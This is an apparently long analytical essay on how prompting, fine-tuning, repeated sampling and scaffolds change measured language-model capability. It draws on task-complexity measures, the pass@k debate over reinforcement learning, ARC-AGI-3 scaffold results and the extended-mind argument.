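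An experiment with a much larger network also counts against premise 2. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried the same set of prompting and training methods on two versions of Olmo3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One version had random weights, and the other had already been trained on a large body of text. Their best scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were 1.1% for the random version and 67.6% for the trained one. Unlimited training would presumably close the gap, since training produced the better version. Premise 2 is therefore plausible only if elicitation may include any amount of training, and the natural reply is to limit how much training counts as elicitation.

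### Limiting the information that elicitation supplies

One way to set a limit is to measure how much information the elicitor adds to what the weights already contain. This idea grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, when it learns to predict text. Post-training, the later training meant to make it useful to people, mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

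The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with the length of a computer program. A task T consists of possible inputs, a probability distribution over them and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score on T is its average score over inputs drawn from that distribution. They then define three quantities for a target score δ and a model with weights θ:

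- C(T, δ), the task complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ.
- C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it may also use the weights θ.
- I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ) is the information that the model contains about the task.

On this account, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report how the score rises as programs get longer. They set no cutoff for "short" because they see no principled way to choose one.

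Here a program is a Python script together with everything it supplies to the model, which may be a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore be compared by program length. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, longer ones contained training examples and the longest contained changes to the weights. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so each measured length is only an upper limit on the minimum.

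Before any adaptation, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. That is far too little data to teach a model English and arithmetic, so the weights must already have contained most of what the model needed to solve these problems.

Other scores required far longer programs. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, approached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 50 billion bits, or roughly 16 bits per parameter, which is enough to rewrite the whole network. A program that long could contain a different model, so it no longer makes sense to say that it draws out an ability of the original.

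A claim that a model can do school mathematics should also specify how well. Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues, pointed out that performance often keeps improving as fine-tuning continues, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a moderate score may need little information even if a very high one needs a great deal. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

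In the study, post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. The pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. But the post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and for the study's instruction-following test, so post-training may also have taught the models these particular tasks.

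Even a short program can contain the answers to a test. An answer key for 1,000 questions with four options each takes only 2,000 bits, so a program of 4,358 bits could include it. Such a key would be useless on new questions, which is why the definition averages over a distribution of problems rather than a fixed list.

### Search costs and control tasks

The length of a program doesn't reflect how hard it was to find. If testers try a million prompts and keep the best, their choice supplies at most about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The search might still be very expensive. Typing the answer into the prompt is free, yet it supplies all the information needed. A limit on information is better for someone who wants to know what a model learned in training, while a limit on money or computation is better for a safety evaluator concerned with misuse.

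Some elicitation requires little by either measure. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made large language models much better at arithmetic and other reasoning problems. The sentence is the same for every question, so whoever writes it doesn't need to know any of the answers. It plausibly helps by leading the model to write out intermediate steps, which then become part of its input. It is hard to see how it could add an ability to do arithmetic.

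In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When they forced every response to begin with the word "Alright", the model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the unaltered model's success rate varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and the opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

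Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it can add an ability as well as draw one out. Probes raise a similar problem. These are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe may have found the property in the network or learned to compute it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to tell these apart. They assigned each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe does well on arbitrary labels too, its success with parts of speech is poor evidence about the network.

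The same check works for elicitation. Testers can apply a fine-tuning method to a task with random answers, which the model can't already know. If the model learns this task as readily as the real one, the method is powerful enough to teach, and success on the real task is weak evidence of what the model could do before fine-tuning.

A test by Zhong and Andreas can serve as such a control. They gave each of 262,144 pairs of numbers a random value and trained networks to memorise the list. Fully trained networks memorised about 80% of it, but random networks with trained embeddings memorised only about 5%. The trained embeddings could therefore store few answers, which supports the view that the frozen layers did the computation in the addition tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the networks in the memorisation test had 128 numbers per token, not the 1,024 used for addition, and larger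 embeddings can store more.

Testers can also keep the task the same and replace the network. The random version of Olmo3 7B scored only 1.1% on school mathematics, which suggests that prompting and fine-tuning alone can't teach the subject at the lengths tested.

### Handing over part of a solution

Limits can also apply to what the elicitor has to know. Someone can ask a model to write out its reasoning without knowing the answer, but they need a solution before they can supply the first half of it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a solution agents had to be given before they did better. The agents worked on scientific tasks in eight areas, and the study also compared the influence of models and scaffolds.

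They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed runs. Then they started new attempts partway through the saved runs, after either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software replayed those steps, including the tool calls, so the new agent took over with the earlier run's history and results.

In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a program to predict the properties of materials, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. Steps from failed runs made little difference. Early steps didn't help in hypothesis-driven tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from spectra or identifying unknown ions in a solution, or in planning the synthesis of a molecule. Success in these tasks rose only when the agents received a nearly complete solution.

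Agents on the procedural tasks seem to have lacked something small, such as the right way to begin, and to have been able to do the rest themselves. On the harder tasks, success after so much help is weak evidence of the agent's own ability, because the steps it was given completed most of the task. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may need less help.

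But replaying steps also shortens the task, which could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a task has 12 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It will finish the whole task about 7% of the time, about 11% if someone supplies the first two steps, and 80% if only one step remains, even though it is equally good at every step. Testers could separate the two explanations by measuring how often an agent gets each step right, then checking whether an early hint raises its completion rate by more than shortening the task alone would.

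### Many attempts and lucky guesses

Extra attempts are another way to draw out a success without telling the model anything. Researchers measure their effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02. Its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. To get a steadier estimate of pass@k, researchers usually record more than k attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success.

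An average pass@1 can hide large differences between problems. If a model solves every problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@100 is 87%. If it always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is the same but its pass@100 is only 2%. How pass@k grows with k therefore shows whether successes are spread thinly over many problems or concentrated on a few.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k at large k to estimate the full range of problems a model could solve. They acknowledge that the measure becomes trivial if k is astronomically large, since even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually produce every correct solution. They use values such as 128 or 1,024, which are practical to test.

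But guessing can raise pass@k even at values of k that are practical to run. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. A program that only guessed would solve about 23% of the problems at k = 256 and about 64% at k = 1,024. A model that can narrow the answer to 50 candidates and picks one at random succeeds on 2% of attempts. Its pass@k is the same as that of a model that reasons correctly 2% of the time and otherwise gets the problem wrong.

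To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. A pre-trained model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning. On the harder AIME, it had solved seven, and they found correct reasoning for five of the six they could judge. These checks make pure guessing an unlikely explanation, but the AIME sample is very small. Programming problems provide better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

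### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Most of the recent interest in pass@k comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many reasoning models. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers agree that this raises pass@1 but disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

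Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after this training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The base models also solved nearly every AIME problem that the trained ones solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes correct solutions more frequent without introducing new kinds of reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

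Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A distilled model stayed well above its base model at all values of k. This makes sense because a worked solution can contain a step that the model would never have found, while a checker's verdict only indicates whether the model's own attempt was right.

The same difference suggests why reinforcement learning might fail to add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems the model never solves provide no successful attempts to learn from. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will produce at least one success about 15% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%. The paper argues that training on problems in a suitable order, called a curriculum,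 can overcome this barrier. It accepts large-k tests as the measure, so a model has gained new capacity if it solves problems that its base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

Others had already argued in 2025 that the training can add abilities. Liu, Diao and colleagues claimed that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues claimed that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The idea of combining skills makes the dispute harder to settle. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a base model gets each one right on 10% of attempts. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail at k = 256. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 59% of the time. Measured by whole problems, the training has added an ability, even though it has only made the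 model more reliable at steps it could already do.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement in individual tokens. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version of it that they had trained with reinforcement learning. Where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else they let the base model write. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet this hybrid achieved 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems. They then repeated the comparison with far more attempts:

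| Share of AIME problems solved | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears at k = 256, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid solves more problems than the trained model, so training produced useful choices that don't show up in the trained model's own results at large k. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions that the base model couldn't reach, because no finite number of attempts shows everything a model could write.

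The trained model chose about 4% of the tokens in the hybrid's responses, which averaged 6,217 tokens, so it made roughly 250 choices in each one. A fixed phrase can't replace these choices, because they depended on the problem and on everything written so far. "Alright" alone achieved 35% of the improvement, and rules that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before it checks its work, pushed the success rate below that of the base model. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words. Measured by information, the trained model gave much more help than the prompt "Let's think step by step" does.

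Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning without training. They used power sampling, which shifts probability further towards the whole responses a model was already most likely to give. This should work as well as reinforcement learning if reinforcement learning only favours responses that were already probable. For three base models, power sampling achieved between 18% and 27% of reinforcement learning's improvement on an easier mathematics test, but it gave no consistent benefit on AIME. So the base model can produce correct solutions, but its probabilities are a poor guide to which ones are correct, and the checker used in training supplied that information.

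Yue and colleagues have further evidence that the solutions were already available. They measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's responses, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical responses. But this test covered only two problems. It also averages over all the tokens in a response, so a response can score as typical even if it depends on many choices that the base model would seldom make. For example, suppose the base model would have chosen 250 of a response's 6,200 tokens only a fifth of the time. The response's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its tokens are on average, would be only about 7% higher than if the base model had been certain of those 250.

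Both sides can accept most of these results because they apply different standards. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, which solving a problem once in 256 attempts doesn't meet, so under their definition reinforcement learning does add abilities. Yue and colleagues ask whether a model can succeed at all in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning mostly didn't add abilities to the models they tested.

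In practice, the difference matters mainly when nobody can check the answers. A scaffold for programming can collect 256 attempts from a base model, run the tests on each and submit one that passes. This takes more computation, but it turns a rare success into a dependable one. Without a way to recognise the right answer, the same 256 attempts leave the user with one good solution among many bad ones.

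## One model, different scaffolds

A scaffold also controls how much a model remembers of its own work, and this alone can greatly raise the model's score. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses a key, undoes a move or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must experiment to learn which objects move, how they affect each other and what completes a level. Later levels require the player to combine lessons from earlier ones.

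If a person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for that level is (h/a)², up to a cap somewhat above the human standard. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches human efficiency on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Reasoning and tool calls between moves don't count as actions, so they don't lower the score.

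Anyone can inspect the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it sends only to companies that agree not to keep the data. It reserves another 55 for its competition.

### What carries over from one move to the next

ARC Prize's Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same prompt and no tools. According to the prompt, the model is playing a game, should try to win, and will see its whole reply on the next turn. But a reasoning model writes private reasoning before it replies, and the scaffold discards this reasoning after each action. Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a blue block is a switch, but replies only with "move left". On move 13 it can see the record of its moves but not its earlier reasoning, so it has to discover the switch again.

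OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second way the model loses memory. When the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages, a process OpenAI calls rolling truncation. At one character per cell, a board takes up 4,096 characters, so the model can see about 42 boards at most. In a long game, it eventually can't see the first levels.

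OpenAI's products, by contrast, use retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the history from one call to the next. They also use compaction, as Codex does, to summarise the oldest messages instead of deleting them. Neither setting changes the weights or gives the model any information about the game that it hasn't already seen or worked out.

### Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

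In July 2026, OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official scaffold and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The model produced about a sixth as many output tokens with the two settings on, so a larger inference budget can't explain the improvement. OpenAI didn't publish a score with only one setting on, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

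ARC Prize ran its own comparison in September, testing Astra on the semi-private games. Its second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, retains private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
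|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter produced a higher score at a lower cost than the Standard scaffold in every row. The gap in scores ranges from 36 percentage points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard scaffold.

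That last row also helps separate the effects of the two settings. If "none" means that Astra wrote no private reasoning, retaining reasoning could not have made a difference. The gain from 35.2% to 96.7% would then have to come from compaction or another difference between the scaffolds. Losing old boards and notes may therefore have hurt Astra at least as much as losing its private reasoning.

In the Standard scaffold, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the scaffold carries forward. At low effort it would do some of that working in private and lose it, and at high effort it might reason well enough on each turn to make up for the loss. Comparing Astra's visible notes with no effort and with low effort would test this. The difference may also be partly due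 to chance, because ARC Prize reports only a single run for each setting.

Reasoning effort made hardly any difference in the Provider Adapter. It may still matter there, since all six scores are so close to 100% that these games leave almost no room for a difference to appear.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. When both models use the Standard scaffold, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a large improvement and can't be due to a difference in scaffold.

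### The dispute over a fair scaffold

ARC Prize argues that the Standard scaffold allows a direct comparison between companies and provides all the information needed to solve each game, while leaving the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. Astra partly succeeded, keeping compact notes in its own algebraic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms.

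The foundation also wants to avoid measuring the intelligence of whoever built the scaffold. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a scaffold with access to only three of the public games. On a variant of a game outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On yet another, it scored 0.0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such engineering doesn't carry over to games its builders haven't seen. The 97.1% score counts against that conclusion, and the evidence fits a weaker claim, that the scaffold helped with some unfamiliar games and not with others.

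OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and Codex already use retained reasoning and compaction, and that its models learned to use them in training. A test that removes these features measures the model under conditions that most of its users never encounter. A uniform interface may also suit some models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models were not tested with equivalent scaffolds.

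François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that he rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings. ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for results from both scaffolds, labelled separately, and leaves tools such as code execution off by default.

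Other testers have gone further towards OpenAI's position. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of long professional tasks that runs each model in its maker's own scaffold where possible. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% in Claude Code, while GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% in Codex. The ranking helps people choose between products, but the order might reverse if both models used the same scaffold.

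The two sides measure different things, both of which people call raw intelligence. ARC Prize's Standard result is close to a minimal-scaffold score, and the Provider Adapter result is closer to a best-elicited score. Astra's 62.7% is good evidence of how well it manages with only its own visible notes, but it greatly underestimates what Astra can do, because the same weights did far better when only the memory was improved.

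### Perfect scores on the public games

More dramatic claims about scaffolds come from outside the official tests. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 running in its toolkit for building agents. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an official score of 30.16% for the same model at high effort. Strands attributes the difference to intelligence left unused without a scaffold.

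The two scores come from different tests. Strands doesn't say which games it used, but it reports 25, the same number as in the public set. Its agent could also search files and run programs, and wrote 734 scripts, whereas the official test allowed no tools. NVIDIA similarly reports that Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public set in NVIDIA's own scaffold. It warns that the gap between this result and the official score doesn't measure the scaffold's contribution, because the games, the reasoning setting and much else differed.

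A perfect score on the public set is also, by itself, weak evidence of intelligence. To make this point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. Nothing suggests that Strands or NVIDIA replayed human moves, but their designers could have studied the games.

It is not even clear which set is harder. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while the later testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description. The Decoder's headline claim that Sol beat Opus 5 therefore rests on a poor comparison, between Sol's 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5's 30.16% on the semi-private ones.

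*PRO-LONG* (2026), whose design Strands adapted, shows more clearly what the tools do in these systems. The scaffold writes the game's history to a file, and the model searches that file with code. In one run, the agent wrote a program that replayed every recorded action to check whether its model of the game predicted the boards correctly. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

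### Comparisons in which the scaffold mattered less

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether programming assistants with years of commercial engineering behind them get much more out of a model than plain research scaffolds do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. With GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, which makes extra calls to the model to suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them.

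Neither difference was statistically significant. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, so any real difference probably favoured Triframe. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR tested only two models in this comparison, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. The products were also outside their usual setting. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR used the general version of GPT-5, and a version trained for Codex might have done better in that scaffold.

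These results are compatible with the large gap on ARC-AGI-3. METR compared scaffolds that all had what an agent needs for its tasks, while ARC Prize's Standard scaffold deletes information that later levels require. Leaving something essential out of a scaffold can greatly reduce performance, but more elaborate engineering may add little once the scaffold has what the agent needs.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a simple scaffold with an elaborate one across ten open models. For fixing bugs in existing software, the elaborate scaffold mainly helped the weaker models. Scores from a public leaderboard show the same pattern. One elaborate scaffold beat the simple one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 5.5 with a stronger model. But on larger, more open-ended programming tasks, the stronger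 models were the ones that could use the extra features.

Hu and colleagues also found that compressing the history could worsen results when a model had to write a whole program. A summary may keep enough to solve a puzzle, such as its rules, but lose the exact file text that a programmer may need. So the benefit of compaction on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't make it a neutral improvement that every fair test should include.

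### Training a model inside a scaffold

Training makes it harder to say how much of a result belongs to the model. When a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, the model works inside some scaffold and learns the choices that succeed there. If the scaffold always retains private reasoning, copying a plan into the visible reply brings no advantage, so the model may never learn to do it. If it is then moved to a scaffold that discards private reasoning, it will lose its plans. The weights are thus adapted to a particular scaffold, even though the scaffold's code is outside the network.

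Scaffolds can also be adapted to models. According to METR, Claude Code and Codex have been tuned for their makers' models. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so even scaffolds not tuned for a particular model can suit some models better than others.

A scaffold may favor models trained in it, which weakens the idea of a neutral scaffold. A model that does poorly in an unfamiliar scaffold might be unable to solve the task, or its learned habits might just not fit the scaffold. Developers could distinguish these explanations by training copies of one base model in two scaffolds and testing each copy in both. If each copy did best in the scaffold it had trained in, the difference would come from the match between model and scaffold rather than from either scaffold's quality.

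A function can move entirely from the scaffold into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of written-out reasoning, which began as a prompting technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way without a special prompt. Users who saw an improvement in 2022 could attribute it to the prompt, but users of o1 attributed much the same procedure to the model.

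ARC Prize excludes scaffolds built for its games, but a developer could get some of the same benefit by training a model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored lower than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is consistent with specialised training but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic hasn't explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

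### Converting scaffold gains into training compute

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to put prompting, tools and scaffolds on a common scale. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the added technique. If M(T) is a model trained with computation T, and H₁ is a better scaffold than H₀, the gain g satisfies

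S(M(T), H₁) = S(M(gT), H₀)

Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and with the old scaffold the model would need ten times as much training computation to reach 50%. The new scaffold's gain is then 10. Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

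The measure suited a time when developers improved models mainly by making the initial training run larger. It depends on how steeply scores rise with training, so a ten-point gain could match the effect of 2 times as much training on one task and 1,000 times as much on another. On some tasks, there may be no amount of extra training that would match it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without a reasoning stage still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test from 2019, despite years of larger training runs.

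Reinforcement learning has since made the right-hand side of the equation harder to define. A developer can now use extra computation to train a model on more text or to have it practice inside a scaffold, and the two methods produce different models. The recent comparisons by METR and by Hu and colleagues report results in each scaffold side by side, which avoids the problem but gives no common unit.

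### Whether a scaffold is part of the thinker

If a model thinks with the help of stored notes, perhaps the notes belong to the thing that does the thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made an argument of this kind about people in 1998. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Their argument runs as follows:

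1. If something outside the head does the same job as something inside it that we would count as part of the mind, it is part of the mind too.
2. Otto's notebook does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her.
3. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

Under the first premise, known as the parity principle, location doesn't matter in itself. The second premise needs more support, since people don't usually count every book they could consult as part of their memory. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it without question.

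The case for parity is unusually strong for retained reasoning. Within a single reply, a reasoning model reads its own earlier working, and hardly anyone would call that working an outside aid. With retained reasoning, the same network can still read the same text after a move in the game. It is hard to see why the text should stop being part of the model's thinking because a new call has begun. A searchable log is more like Otto's notebook, since the model has to decide to look something up. Text that rolling truncation has deleted fails the test of availability.

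Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument about Otto. They allow that a mind could in principle extend beyond the head, but deny that a notebook works like memory in any way that matters. Human memory has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list. They also accuse defenders of the extended mind of mistaking things that causally interact with a mind for parts of it. The metal strip in a thermostat responds to the room's temperature, but this doesn't make the room part of the strip. Likewise, Astra's higher score with a compaction service doesn't prove that the service is part of the system that thinks.

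Clark replies that connection matters because it lets the notebook play the role of memory, and that connection alone was never meant to be enough. This answers the charge of confusion but leaves the second premise in dispute, since the two sides disagree about how closely the roles must match.

Adams and Aizawa also object that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, while thoughts have meaning of their own. But the words in a language model's private reasoning also get their meaning from human convention. If that excludes retained text from the thinker, it also excludes the reasoning inside a single reply. The thinker would then be only a network that produces one token at a time, which is less than a defender of the bare model would want. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold doesn't test that network alone, because it lets the model reason at length before each move.

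We can often decide who deserves credit for a result by finding out where the useful content came from, even without agreeing on where the mind's boundary lies. A model writes its own retained reasoning, whereas people supply the strategies in a scaffold designed for particular games. A fair comparison with people also requires giving both sides similar resources. ARC Prize's human testers remembered their ideas from one move to the next, so retaining a model's reasoning brings its conditions closer to theirs, while giving it a code interpreter takes them further away.

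## Whether the scaffold's share can be subtracted

If a scaffold added the same number of points to every model's score, we could subtract those points and compare models that ran in different scaffolds. Researchers have tested this by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Their estimates of how much the scaffold matters range from almost nothing to nearly everything, and much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they chose.

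### The additive model on nine scores

The usual way to analyse such an experiment is to write each score as a sum:

score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise

The average covers all the scores in the experiment. A model's effect is its average score across the scaffolds minus the overall average, and a scaffold's effect is its average score across the models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting these three terms, so it is positive when a model and a scaffold work unusually well together. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. If every interaction is zero, all models gain equally from a better scaffold and their ranking never changes.

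*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real problems in Python software. The minimal scaffold shows the model its whole history and every tool, and doesn't retry when a tool fails. The improved scaffold summarises old steps, offers fewer tools and retries after some failures. The full scaffold also checks the model's work, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

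| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Scaffold's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Each scaffold has a different best model. For GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold, the additive terms predict a score of 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2. GLM-5.1 scored 65.5, so the interaction is 2.3 points. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.7 points below its predicted score in the same scaffold.

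If GLM-5.1 had run only in the minimal scaffold and GPT-5.4 only in the full one, subtracting the scaffold effects would give them scores of 57.4 and 58.4. GPT-5.4's lead of 1.0 point would be close to its average lead of 0.8 across the three scaffolds. But a buyer who relied on this result and planned to use the full scaffold would choose the wrong model, because GLM-5.1 leads there by 2.0 points.

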